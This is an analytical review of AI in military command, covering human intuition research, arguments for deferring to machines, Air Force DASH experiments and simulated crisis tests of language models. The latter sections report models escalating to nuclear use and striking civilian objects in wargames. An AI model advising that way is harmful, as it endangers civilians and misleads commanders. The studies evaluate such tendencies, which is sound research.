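*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) makes the stronger argument that command requires a kind of inference that learned models lack and will not gain from more data or computing power.

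Hunter and Bowen contrast induction with abduction. Induction generalizes from cases. If the last twelve bridges on this river were mined, the next one probably is too. Abduction starts from a puzzling fact and looks for the best explanation. If the enemy's guards have left the bridge overnight, they may have mined it, they may be needed elsewhere, or they may want the brigade to cross into an ambush. *Awareness* points out that doctors reason this way when they diagnose, and detectives when they investigate. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, calls abduction the most commonly used inference in intelligence. Hunter and Bowen say that machine learning relies on induction and that the two forms are not interchangeable.

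Abduction involves thinking of possible explanations and then choosing among them. Choosing is partly a calculation, because each explanation makes some further reports more likely than others. Coming up with explanations was long the harder part for computers. In 2018, Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* described an American programme to build an engine that would generate alternative interpretations of events from noisy and conflicting sources. A company working in the field argued that no abductive system could yet do this at scale. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* describes abduction as generally considered the hardest form of reasoning to build into AI.

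Language models can now list explanations for the missing guards in seconds. Their training is inductive, but the list is what abduction is supposed to produce. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* discusses the work of the philosopher Luciana Parisi, who maintains that machine learning already relies on abduction as well as induction. Hunter and Bowen could reply that a model only recombines explanations from old texts and will miss a new trick. That may be true, but staff officers miss new tricks too. An exercise could settle much of this by giving a staff and a model the same puzzling reports and recording how often each lists the true explanation.

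Hunter and Bowen name undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. In 2019 researchers proved that working out who will win the card game Magic: The Gathering is undecidable, and war is surely no simpler. The proof means that computers can't have a perfect general method for predicting the winner, but people don't have such a method either.

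### How experienced commanders choose

The seven-step planning process is based on the idea that good decisions come from comparing options. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, working for the US Army, studied how experienced people decide when they have little time. They interviewed 26 fireground commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. In about 80% of the 156 decisions they identified, the commanders recognized a type of situation and acted on it without comparing options.

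Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The commander notices cues that make a situation look familiar. Once he recognizes it, he knows what to expect next, which goals are realistic and which action usually works. If the action isn't obviously safe, he imagines carrying it out. If it fails in his imagination, he changes it or considers another, and he takes the first that seems good enough. When events contradict his expectations, he reassesses the situation.

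In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as he expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

Military commanders seem to work similarly. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 serving and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they make key planning decisions using professional judgment (in the everyday sense), discretion and intuition. A 2023 US Army handbook on planning lets commanders develop a single course of action when time is extremely short, and says the choice is then often intuitive.

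Klein's research partly supports both sides. Much of the decision-making he describes is pattern recognition, which machine learning does well, so his findings do not support a sharp contrast between human and machine thinking. The lieutenant's decision to leave is harder to automate, because he noticed that the pattern had failed although he had no other to replace it. The evidence is also limited because people described their decisions to Klein afterwards, and their accounts cannot show how often a quick choice was wrong.

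In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors in intuition, agreed that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. Firefighters meet both conditions fairly well, but a general who has fought one war, against an enemy who has since changed tactics, does not.

Machine learning needs much the same conditions as human intuition, which is a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. They give people the advantage in strategy and command, where data is sparse and judgment is difficult, but sparse and irregular experience also makes human intuition unreliable. People may still do better than machines there, but the table doesn't establish this, and both may do badly.

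### When human judgment is poor

Stress can make people misread information that a machine has recorded correctly. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had contributed.

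The Army handbook warns that tired commanders start to leave out important parts of their guidance as operations go on. In calmer settings, experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts clearly did better in only a small minority of the studies.

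A fair comparison between headquarters with and without AI has to count these errors too, though none of this shows that a machine can command.

### What software could do in the war room

The case for using AI extends to the war room, where political leaders and their military advisers consider whether to go to war. Even a sceptic might accept software that helps advisers without choosing for them.

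Software could narrow the list of military options when there is no time to develop them all. Data already exist on terrain, weather and the state of a country's own forces, and a program can check many combinations of these factors. It could also draw diagrams of how an operation might unfold, which would help advisers picture it and explain it to politicians. Wearable devices could warn people that they have slept too little or are reacting slowly, and an adviser who gets such a warning might ask a colleague to check her work.

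The first use seems the riskiest, because the enemy's intentions are much harder to learn than the weather, and leaders may never see an option that the program removes early. Monitoring fatigue doesn't require forecasting the enemy, but it does require intimate data, so users would have to consent and the data would need strong protection from foreign intelligence services. Each use has a plausible benefit, but someone would still have to weigh it against the risks, including automation bias.

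### The case for deferring to a machine

An essay in War on the Rocks makes the bolder argument that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic decisions even though humans may not be able to understand its most decisive recommendations. In 2016 a move that commentators first suspected was a mistake helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. If AI can find moves like that in war, commanders who follow only advice they understand will reject its most valuable recommendations.

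Suppose a program is right 90% of the time about whether a building holds a headquarters, an officer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the program will be right in 69% of those. If the officer overrules the program every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. He should overrule it only when he has a specific reason to think the case is different, such as information the program lacks.

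Some philosophers object that a person who defers on a moral question has not appreciated the reasons for acting. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2019) accepts that something may be missing, but argues that deferring could still be right in almost every case where someone can't otherwise learn the moral truth without substantial sacrifice, and that a person who refuses is apt to do something wrong. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz's *Deference to opaque systems and morally exemplary decisions* (2024) as a general defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Fritz's central point is that even if a decision made by deferring lacks some moral value, that is rarely a practical reason not to defer to a system that reliably leads to the right action. Someone who overrules such a system to keep his decision admirable puts his own virtue ahead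 of the people the decision affects.

The lieutenant at the kitchen fire couldn't explain his decision either, which weakens the objection that AI is opaque. But Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people and AI are not equally opaque, because people who give reasons tend to regulate their later behaviour to match. A commander who tells his staff that he is holding the reserve because he expects an attack from the north will feel some pressure to release it if the north stays quiet. Peters argues that explanations of AI decisions don't regulate the AI's later behaviour in this way, so a plausible explanation may give false reassurance about what the AI will recommend next.

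The weak point in the case for deference is its assumption that the program is reliable. AlphaGo's designers could test it in as many games as they liked, and the rules determined who had won. Analysts can check a program's record on thousands of buildings, so an officer may have good grounds to defer to it on the next one. There is no comparable record for decisions to commit a reserve or start a war, so a commander may be unable to tell whether a strange recommendation is brilliant or disastrous.

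### "Cannot" and "should not"

People who want to keep human commanders often argue both that machines cannot do the job and that they should not do it. Hunter and Bowen's argument is of the first kind, as is much of Johnson's. Claims about what machines cannot do depend on the type of system and can go out of date, as the view that computers can't generate explanations probably has.

Even if a program had a long, well-checked record of better command decisions than any general, people could still object to relying on it, partly because nobody can punish it. Citizens can vote out a government, and a court martial can try an officer. This is a reason to hold somebody responsible for adopting the program's advice, though it doesn't show that the person should ignore the advice.

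Another objection is that people whose lives are at stake deserve a decision from someone morally responsible for it, as a defendant deserves a judge. This objection seems weak for factual questions. If officers mistake 20 in every thousand buildings for military ones and the program mistakes only 10, relying on the officers would mean ten more mistaken strikes. Most families living nearby would surely prefer the program.

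Officers who defer to the software for years may also lose the practical wisdom they need when it fails or the enemy jams it. This claim is partly a prediction about people, and training without the software might prevent the loss.

The objection is much stronger for judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The case for deferring to software depends on its record of being right, which requires a standard to check against. A prediction about a building's contents can be checked against what is there, but there is no agreed standard for how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth, so nobody can say that a program gets such questions right 90% of the time. In a democracy, that judgment belongs to elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them. A commander makes the judgment himself if he scores the outcomes before seeing the software's ranking, but if he sees the ranking first, he may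 only be approving scores that an engineer chose.

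## What tests of AI in planning and crises have found

Researchers who test AI on military decisions have to settle what counts as a good decision. They can score a plan's outcome in a simulator or ask experts whether the plan would work. Experts disagree about the right choice in a crisis, so researchers mostly record what a model chooses and how its choices change with the circumstances.

### A river crossing in StarCraft II

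In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a general-purpose language model could draft courses of action. They used GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that reads images, without training either one further. They put instructions, short extracts from military doctrine and the details of a mission into the prompt, the text the model responds to.

The mission was to cross a river using four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The attacker had 16 units, nine of them armoured, and the defender had 17. The prompt gave the type and exact position of every unit on both sides, information a real staff would almost never have. The model gave each friendly unit one order, either to move to a point and fight any enemy it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

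Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with game units standing for tanks, infantry and aircraft. A script controlled the enemy. Enemy ground units held fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything in range, while enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each unit that retreated over a bridge.

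Each version of the system produced five plans, and each plan was run ten times in StarCraft II. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 results per version are closer to a sample of five than of 50. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the scores, and the best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

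The expert and the software each had an advantage in the comparison. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard, whereas the software's units followed their opening orders to the end. But the feedback used to improve the software's plans consisted of two instructions that the researchers had written in advance. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, and the second was to split most of the ground force into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery. Some of the tactical thinking in the improved plans therefore came from the researchers.

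COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the expert or the earlier AI systems did, and the total score can hide this. If all 16 units cross, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten of its own scores 230 (160 + 170 − 100), the same as a plan that destroys ten and loses three (160 + 100 − 30), though few commanders would consider the two equal. Seizing the objective, the purpose of the mission, earns no points of its own. The point values are judgments in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and different values could have changed which system scored highest.

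The experiment shows that a 2023 language model could, in seconds, turn a written mission into orders that a simulator could execute. It is weak evidence of how those orders would fare against an opponent who reacts. Goecks and Waytowich call the simulated enemy simplistic and want future simulations to model enemy commanders' intentions.

### The Air Force's 2025 sprints

The US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, software teams spent up to two weeks building tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle management crews worked through simulated combat with and without the software, and assessors compared the results.

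The published figures come from the Air Force and the Pentagon, which have an interest in the programme's success. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first sprint. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) describes the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third.

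| Sprint | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against something on the battlefield | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors on par with human errors |
| July | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Accuracy on par with people; one tool's recommendations about 70% valid |
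| September | Draft courses of action | Under one minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people |

In April the crews worked without the tools, then used them in similar scenarios. Practice could therefore explain some of the seven-fold improvement, but probably not all of it. The assessors could have separated the two effects by giving half the crews the tools first.

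In the July sprint, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of a tool's solutions are valid, about 90 of every 300 are not. An officer who spent one minute checking each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours, so the extra options are useful only if the software ranks the good ones first. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, told DefenseScoop that the tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent, but he gave no figure for how often the top-ranked one was valid.

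In the experiments, about 70% of one tool's outputs were valid. Ohlund also projected that a single fix would have raised that share to more than 90%. An officer involved in the experiments has said publicly that the machines produced more plans, and produced them faster, but that the plans were not always workable, which fits the measured figure.

September's result, 97% against 48%, is the most striking of the three. It compares the best tool with typical human performance, and picking the best of several tools overstates how well the software performs. Suppose that seven tools each have a true rate of 90% for producing viable plans, and that assessors check 30 plans from each. At least one tool would score 97% or higher, with 29 or more viable plans, about three times in four. But this kind of luck can't explain a gap as wide as the one reported, so the best tool probably did outperform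 the crews on whatever the assessors measured.

It is less clear what they measured. Henley doesn't say how many plans were judged, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The CADET test two decades earlier was small, but it hid this from its graders. Ohlund says the tools took account of fuel, time and routes. A program can check every plan against such limits before displaying it, while a person working quickly may forget one. If "viable" mainly meant staying within those limits, the result is believable and useful, but it doesn't show that the plans would have beaten an enemy.

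The share of plans that are viable also differs from the chance that a crew ends up with a viable plan. If a crew drafts three plans, each with a 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is about 86%, assuming their faults are independent. Comparing the plans and discarding the bad ones is part of a staff's job.

The time saved also depends on how long checking takes. If a tool drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, but an officer then takes ten minutes to verify it, the saving falls from 18 minutes to eight. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That suggests the tool produces drafts that still need finishing, which is a more modest claim than readers might infer from the 97% figure.

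### The first simulated crises

The first tests of language models in international crises used systems that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of eight invented nations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

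*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The study is especially valuable because most later crisis tests don't compare models with people.

### Nuclear crises between frontier models

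In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to strategic nuclear war.

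In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. When a model took a nuclear-level action, anything from a threat to a strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In open-ended games it rarely went beyond nuclear threats, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. If deadlines made no difference and the six wins fell at random among the 12 games, all six would be in deadline games about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne noticed the pattern after the games, and the deadlines were part of particular scenarios. Two of the four deadline scenarios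 involved an expected nuclear first strike or the overthrow of the government, either of which could make a player more aggressive even without a deadline.

Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, according to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict this, describing GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

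The rules help explain why nuclear use was so common. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The most extreme nuclear threats had limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios also pushed the models towards escalation. In one, they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered".

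These rules didn't determine the outcome, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne also had the models play both sides across the tournament, and each kept its distinctive style. The differences between models are therefore better supported than the overall rate of nuclear use, which might fall sharply under rules that rewarded a settlement. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding.

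### Civilian targets

A commander using AI for conventional operations may care more about which targets it proposes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the states involved. He counted how often the models attacked civilian objects and those with both civilian and military uses. He also tracked a simulated casualty value, which estimates how much civilian harm a model would accept.

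All three models attacked civilian objects, which violates the legal duty to distinguish them from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is partly a choice about how much legal and moral risk to accept. The gap between Llama and Gemini supports this, at least for the versions he tested. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because people might also accept more harm as a war gets worse, and he reports no comparison with human players. He tested general-purpose models and says his results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

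### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers turned the full set of scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

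The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Models that showed restraint in one area did not reliably show it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, yet it chose not to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time.

Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with 25% for DeepSeek and 72% for Gemini. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it in all five runs only 44% of the time, so this is less erratic than it sounds. But in 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce a different kind of advice.

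The models ran at a setting that samples among likely answers, so the same prompt can produce different ones. A headquarters could choose a setting that makes the answers more repeatable, but this would hide the model's uncertainty without reducing it. Running the prompt several times and showing the spread of answers would give the officer more information.

Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The difference is not necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models' answers sometimes cited them. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

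To test wording, the researchers added sentences that put the state's survival at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt changed models' decisions, and Touchent, who found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

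GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's tournament. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games against other models in the tournament, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on the benchmark. A game offers many chances to use a weapon, but even a 2% chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of the deadline games. The rest of the gap must come from the setting, such as the rewards, the opponent and the build-up of earlier moves. A nuclear-use rate for GPT-5.2 would therefore mean very little without a description of the test.

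The answer options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. Apparent unwillingness to compromise may therefore partly reflect which compromises were offered. This could also help explain why no player chose any of the eight concessions in Payne's games.

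### What a simulated crisis can show

The table lists the models used for each result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are for older systems. The official accounts of DASH do not name the models, if any, that the tools used.

| Test | Models | Size | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goecks and Waytowich | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 with vision | 5 plans per version, 10 runs each | One expert, 15 trials |
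| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 simulations | None |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | About 380,000 answers | None |

Newer models may behave better or worse than those already tested, and only new tests can show which. When a headquarters upgrades the model in its software, the earlier test results may therefore no longer apply.

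A more lasting problem is that the stakes are imaginary. A model given a scenario about State Alpha and State Beta may treat it as a game and play to win, as a person might. If it treated the threat as real, it could behave more cautiously or just the same, and researchers can't determine which from a simulation alone.

The models in the crisis tests also acted without a staff. In a real headquarters, intelligence officers would question the model's assessment of the enemy, lawyers would object to some targets, and a commander could reject the recommendation entirely. A staff might catch most of the model's bad advice, or might accept it. Finding out requires experiments with human users.

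Finally, nobody knows the right answers to the questions in these tests. Jensen and colleagues chose not to collect expert answers as a standard because experts can disagree sharply. A model that never threatens nuclear war is not necessarily giving better advice, since a threat might sometimes prevent an attack. These studies measure a model's tendencies, and calling a tendency too aggressive requires a further argument about what a sensible government would do.

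Defenders of these studies can reply that human wargames share most of the same faults. The players know that nobody will die, the designers write the scenario and the rules, a large game may run only once, and there is no answer key. Payne adds that models can play thousands of games, which would be too expensive with people. This reply answers critics who trust human wargames but dismiss AI simulations as artificial.

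AI simulations have one advantage over human wargames as evidence. Researchers can test the same model that a headquarters plans to use, with the same instructions and data, whereas a human wargame may have a colonel play the president. None of the studies in the table tested a military system this way, but a defence ministry could.

Running a thousand games with one model shows fairly precisely how that model plays that game, but it doesn't make the scenario more realistic. It also samples only one model's habits, whereas a thousand human players would bring different experience and temperaments. Human wargames are most useful for exposing problems that planners had overlooked, which doesn't require knowing how often each outcome occurs. The precision gained from repetition is therefore less of an advantage than it seems. Payne's and Drinkall's results are likewise strongest as evidence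 that certain failures can happen.

For the same reason, a bad result in a simulation is more informative than a good one. If a model attacks a civilian object when an ordinary prompt allows it to, the buyer knows that the model needs a safeguard. The buyer learns much less from 30 simulations without such an attack, because a model that attacks a civilian object in one simulation out of ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred would take about 300 simulations without such an attack, and the result would hold only for scenarios like the ones tested.

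## How people rely on a machine's recommendation

The crisis tests did not establish whether a staff would catch a model's bad advice. A recommendation helps or harms only if someone acts on it, so the value of the software depends partly on how people respond to its advice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to doubt it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled as a launcher. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher in plain view. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice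 despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

In both cases, how much people rely on the machine doesn't match how reliable it is. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this problem in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which requires more than trusting a system to the right degree overall.

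Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An analyst accepts 80 of its answers, as many as it got right, but picks them at random. He accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That makes him right 68 times, but he would have been right 80 times if he had accepted every answer. He relied too much on the program in 16 cases and too little in another 16. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes this kind of loss, which comes from failing to see when the AI is the better judge, from the loss caused by accepting too many or too few recommendations.

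### A survey experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After most first answers, a "team member" suggested an answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs. The researchers described this team member as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the suggestion was right.

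People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

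These rates show who listens to AI but not who over-relies on it, because they count good and bad changes alike. A more informative measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. Among people who did poorly in practice, they found that this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at picking out its good advice.

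### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This group came from all nine countries and had done the task in 2022.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

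| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. They are about twice the figures above them because roughly half of the advice was wrong.

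The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the comparison group 52%, which is close to guessing. If first answers in the real rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 10% of the cases where it could have, and the comparison group in about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

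Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, more than half of those invited did not complete the survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues think the gap in time matters little, since recognizing an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They also found no significant link between AI background and following wrong advice, which makes knowledge of AI a less likely explanation. However, their statistical model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the nine-country survey. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice something the software had missed.

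Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that the two groups were equally averse. That conclusion is doubtful because, if half of the advice was correct, their count implies that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who did so well in practice. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet's answer was already correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice.

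The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the team member was described as extensively tested. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-founded confidence. It would be sensible if such descriptions were true, but it also means that a vendor's exaggerated claims could mislead the cadets.

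### Patriot and Aegis

An organization can build over-reliance into its procedures. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can identify incoming aircraft and missiles and fire at them with little or no human input. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the two systems work similarly, but the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to make more of the decisions themselves.

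During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, puts much of the blame on naive trust in automation. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired and destroyed the F-18. The added human check failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do.

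The crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Suppose a system detected all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would still raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. A crew that knew only that the system classified 99.99% of aircraft correctly would trust those alarms too much.

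The crew of the Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the case as a bias against automation, but *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, although one of the system's engineers had argued fiercely for such an indicator. Operators therefore had to compare readings taken at different times, and only about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The crew may therefore have misread the display without distrusting the computer. If so, a clearer display would have helped more than instructions to trust the computer.

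### Time pressure

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that time limits and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias. A rushed officer has less time to check the machine's recommendation and might accept it unchecked, or might ignore it and act out of habit.

In the nine-country survey, participants were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. However, those rounds combined tighter time limits with more heavily obscured aircraft, so the effect of time pressure can't be isolated. It is also reasonable to rely more on advice when something is hard to see.

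*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that practice can speed up quick reactions but not careful reasoning. It proposes that commanders work through the hard decisions about autonomous systems before an operation begins. A staff could do the same for decision support by agreeing in advance which recommendations need confirmation from another source. An officer with one minute to decide would then only have to apply the agreed rule.

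### Showing uncertainty

Showing uncertainty can help people decide what to check. Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. It marks 20 labels as doubtful, and half of those are wrong. If an analyst has time to check only 20 labels thoroughly, checking the doubtful ones would find 10 errors, while checking 20 at random would find about four. The other 10 errors are among the labels the program marked as confident, so the analyst should still sample some of those.

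A commander can also use ranges to judge whether to wait for more information. In the three-plan example, the best choice changes when the chance of a strong enemy passes about 24%. If the staff's range is 5% to 15%, refining the estimate won't change the choice. If the range is 15% to 30%, the commander may want to wait.

Waiting for a narrower range may gain him little. Even at 30%, the bold plan falls only 0.8 points behind the middle plan. If he would otherwise choose the bold plan, narrowing the range can therefore gain him at most 0.8 points, and he should act now if the delay would lose him more than that. Software that shows only "15% to 30%" could lead him to delay for no good reason. It would help more if it also showed the percentage at which the recommendation changes and how many points he would lose by choosing wrongly.

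Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that ordinary people can use probabilities to make decisions. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide when to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions on average than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Unlike a frost, however, a military threat can get worse while someone decides, because the enemy may use the delay to move his reserves.

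### Explanations

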